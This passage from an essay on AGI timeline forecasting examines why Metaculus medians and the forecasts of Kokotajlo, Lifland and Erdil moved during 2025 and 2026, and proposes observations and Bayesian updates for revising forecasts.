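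In 2025, the median date moved later by more than three years, and little of that change came from AGI not having arrived in the meantime. Even if forecasters had put 10% of their probability on the months between the first two copies, losing it would have delayed the median by only about a year. They had therefore become less optimistic about AI. Their opinions must also have changed in 2026, when the median moved earlier, because the passing months would have pushed it later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that period, but the timing may be a coincidence, and a pooled forecast doesn't include the forecasters' reasons.

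The question stayed the same throughout, so a new definition can't explain these moves, but new forecasters might. The early 2025 copy shows 1,499 forecasters, and Metaculus listed about 1,900 in October 2026. 80,000 Hours suspects that the site attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. If newcomers expect AGI sooner than the people who joined in 2020, the median can fall without anyone changing their mind.

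### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Kokotajlo and Lifland usually gave reasons, which makes their records more useful. The dates below are their medians for AGI, mostly from the AI Futures Project's history. The medians moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, but often for different reasons.

| Forecaster | Date of change | Median before and after | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | Evidence: surprisingly high scores on two tests |
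| Lifland | Mid-2024 | 2038 to 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| Lifland | December 2024 | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from a new model, and high scores on research tasks |
| Kokotajlo | February 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between tests and real work |
| Lifland | July 2025 | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
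| Kokotajlo | April to November 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | Evidence: progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| Lifland | November 2025 | 2033 to 2035 | Results from a rebuilt model |
| Both | April 2026 | About 18 months earlier | Faster progress in coding, and a lower requirement in Kokotajlo's case |

Lifland's forecast therefore moved four years later during 2025 largely because he replaced a model that contained mistakes, and the new model gave later dates. A reader who took the new date as evidence that AI had fallen four years behind schedule would have overreacted. Kokotajlo changed his forecast more in response to events, but his first revision came from Lifland's argument, so the two changes aren't independent.

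The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons for the change in April 2026. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, mainly because of new measurements. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The longest 80% horizon at the time was about 1.5 hours. On a constant trend, the faster doubling would bring the date forward by about 18 months and the lower requirement by another six, so roughly three-quarters of the change came from measurements. The project's model allows the trend to speed up, so its dates moved less.

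Some of the older dates in the history are also less reliable than they look. The history lists Kokotajlo's median as about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, but both are guesses based on a single probability he gave for 2040. His date of 2030 from November 2020 was for the "point of no return" rather than AGI. The fall from 2070 to 2030 in two years may be partly due to comparing different things.

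Newspapers made a similar mistake in January 2026, when several reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his date for AI disaster. The AI Futures Project complained that the newspapers had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the output of a new model, which used Lifland's assumptions by default. In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

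In August, the AI Futures Project began forecasting what would happen if companies went as fast as the technology allowed. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowing, though its forecasters admitted that they hadn't thought much about this. This change should make its forecast dates a little earlier even if nobody had learned anything new.

METR's findings at Anthropic moved these forecasts earlier again in November. That change came mostly from evidence, but one company supplied most of it, so other forecasters should adjust their estimates less until someone finds a similar speed-up elsewhere.

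Some revisions come from a forecaster's second thoughts rather than from new events. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster first described their views as lying between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at the numbers again and moved towards later dates, writing, "My views aren't that stable on reflection". A change of a few months in anyone's median may reflect only this kind of instability.

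Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts haven't converged after two years of shared evidence. Their medians were about four years apart in January 2026, and a reader pointed out in August that the gap hadn't narrowed, even though Kokotajlo's date was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". They share a model and see the same results, so the evidence so far must have little bearing on whatever they disagree about.

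### Erdil's fall from 40 years to 20

In 2023 Erdil's median forecast was that 99% of current remote jobs would be automated in about 40 years. By 2025 his median for the automation of all remote work, which is slightly harder, was 20 years. A looser definition therefore doesn't explain the shorter forecast.

Modest evidence is enough to justify a change this large. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a median of 40 years in late 2023 implies about a 31% chance by 2045. Raising that to 50% multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which is less than the month-long office work would justify in the example above. When the yearly chance is low, a small change in it moves the median by decades.

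Other sceptics have also moved their estimates earlier. In Forethought, Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that "long" timelines once meant no sign of AGI within 30 years, while many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Because these sceptics had different arguments but shifted in the same direction, they may have underestimated progress for a common reason. Those who still expect AGI in the 2040s should check whether their remaining arguments rely on the same mistake.

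Better test scores alone may not shift Erdil's forecast much further. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Erdil co-founded, is how well they think such scores measure progress towards AGI. To settle that disagreement, forecasters need observations to which the two sides assign clearly different probabilities.

### Observations to fix in advance

The table below lists four such observations for someone who holds the mixture, with a 40% weight on current methods and a median of 2046. The two probabilities in each row are illustrative judgements. The dates are calculated from them using Bayes' rule and do not include the effect of time passing.

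| Observation | Chance if current methods suffice | Chance if they don't | Median if it happens | Median if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes 80% of month-long office projects outside software by the end of 2028 | 60% | 20% | Late 2034 | Late 2054 |
| Outside evaluators find AI progress at least three times as fast as before at two companies by the end of 2028 | 60% | 25% | Late 2035 | 2054 |
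| An AI system runs a shop at a profit for a full year by the end of 2029 | 70% | 35% | Early 2037 | Mid-2055 |
| AI has even odds of completing month-long software tasks by the end of 2028 | 95% | 80% | Late 2043 | Late 2059 |

The software row shows why a missed milestone can matter more than an achieved one. If recent trends continue, AI systems will be able to complete month-long software tasks by 2027 or 2028, so a forecaster would learn little from success but would be surprised by failure.

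Even the small revision for success, which raises the chance of AGI by 2046 only from 49% to 53%, moves the median by almost three years because the mixture puts so little probability in the 2040s. A forecaster should therefore publish the change in the 2046 probability along with the new date, or readers will think the evidence was stronger than it was.

The research speed-up has to be measured rather than taken from staff surveys, which are too unreliable. Redwood Research expected AI to make research engineering about twice as fast inside leading companies by early 2027, without expecting AGI by then, so a twofold gain in engineering is weak evidence of faster progress. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at one company, Anthropic, wouldn't meet the condition in the table either.

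The rows overlap, so a forecaster can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. Running a shop and finishing a month of office work both require long-term planning. If AI manages both, treating the two successes as independent would raise the weight on current methods to 80%. But if nearly every system that could do the office work could also run the shop, success with the shop adds little evidence, and the weight should stay near 67%.

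Growth in computing power needs a different calculation because it bears more on how quickly AI progresses than on which account is right. In the earlier slowdown model, rapid growth lasts until 2030 and the median is late 2044. The median moves to the start of 2048 if growth slows in 2028, and to late 2041 if rapid growth continues until 2032. Each additional year of rapid growth brings the median about 18 months closer. From 2029 onwards, a forecaster can check whether growth has slowed by comparing the largest training runs with those of the year before, though one year's figure may reflect the timing of a single large run.

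Some discoveries would shorten the wait under the slow account. If developers found a way for AI to keep learning on the job as well as people do, a forecaster who had considered this the main missing idea might cut that account's median wait from 39 years to about 20. If the weight on current methods stayed at 40%, the overall median would move to about 2038. Critics have been wrong about missing ideas before, so the forecaster should name the idea now and say how much of the delay they attribute to it.

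A long halt would move the date later without providing evidence about AI's abilities. If governments stopped all frontier training for five years, every forecast date after the start of the halt would move about five years later.
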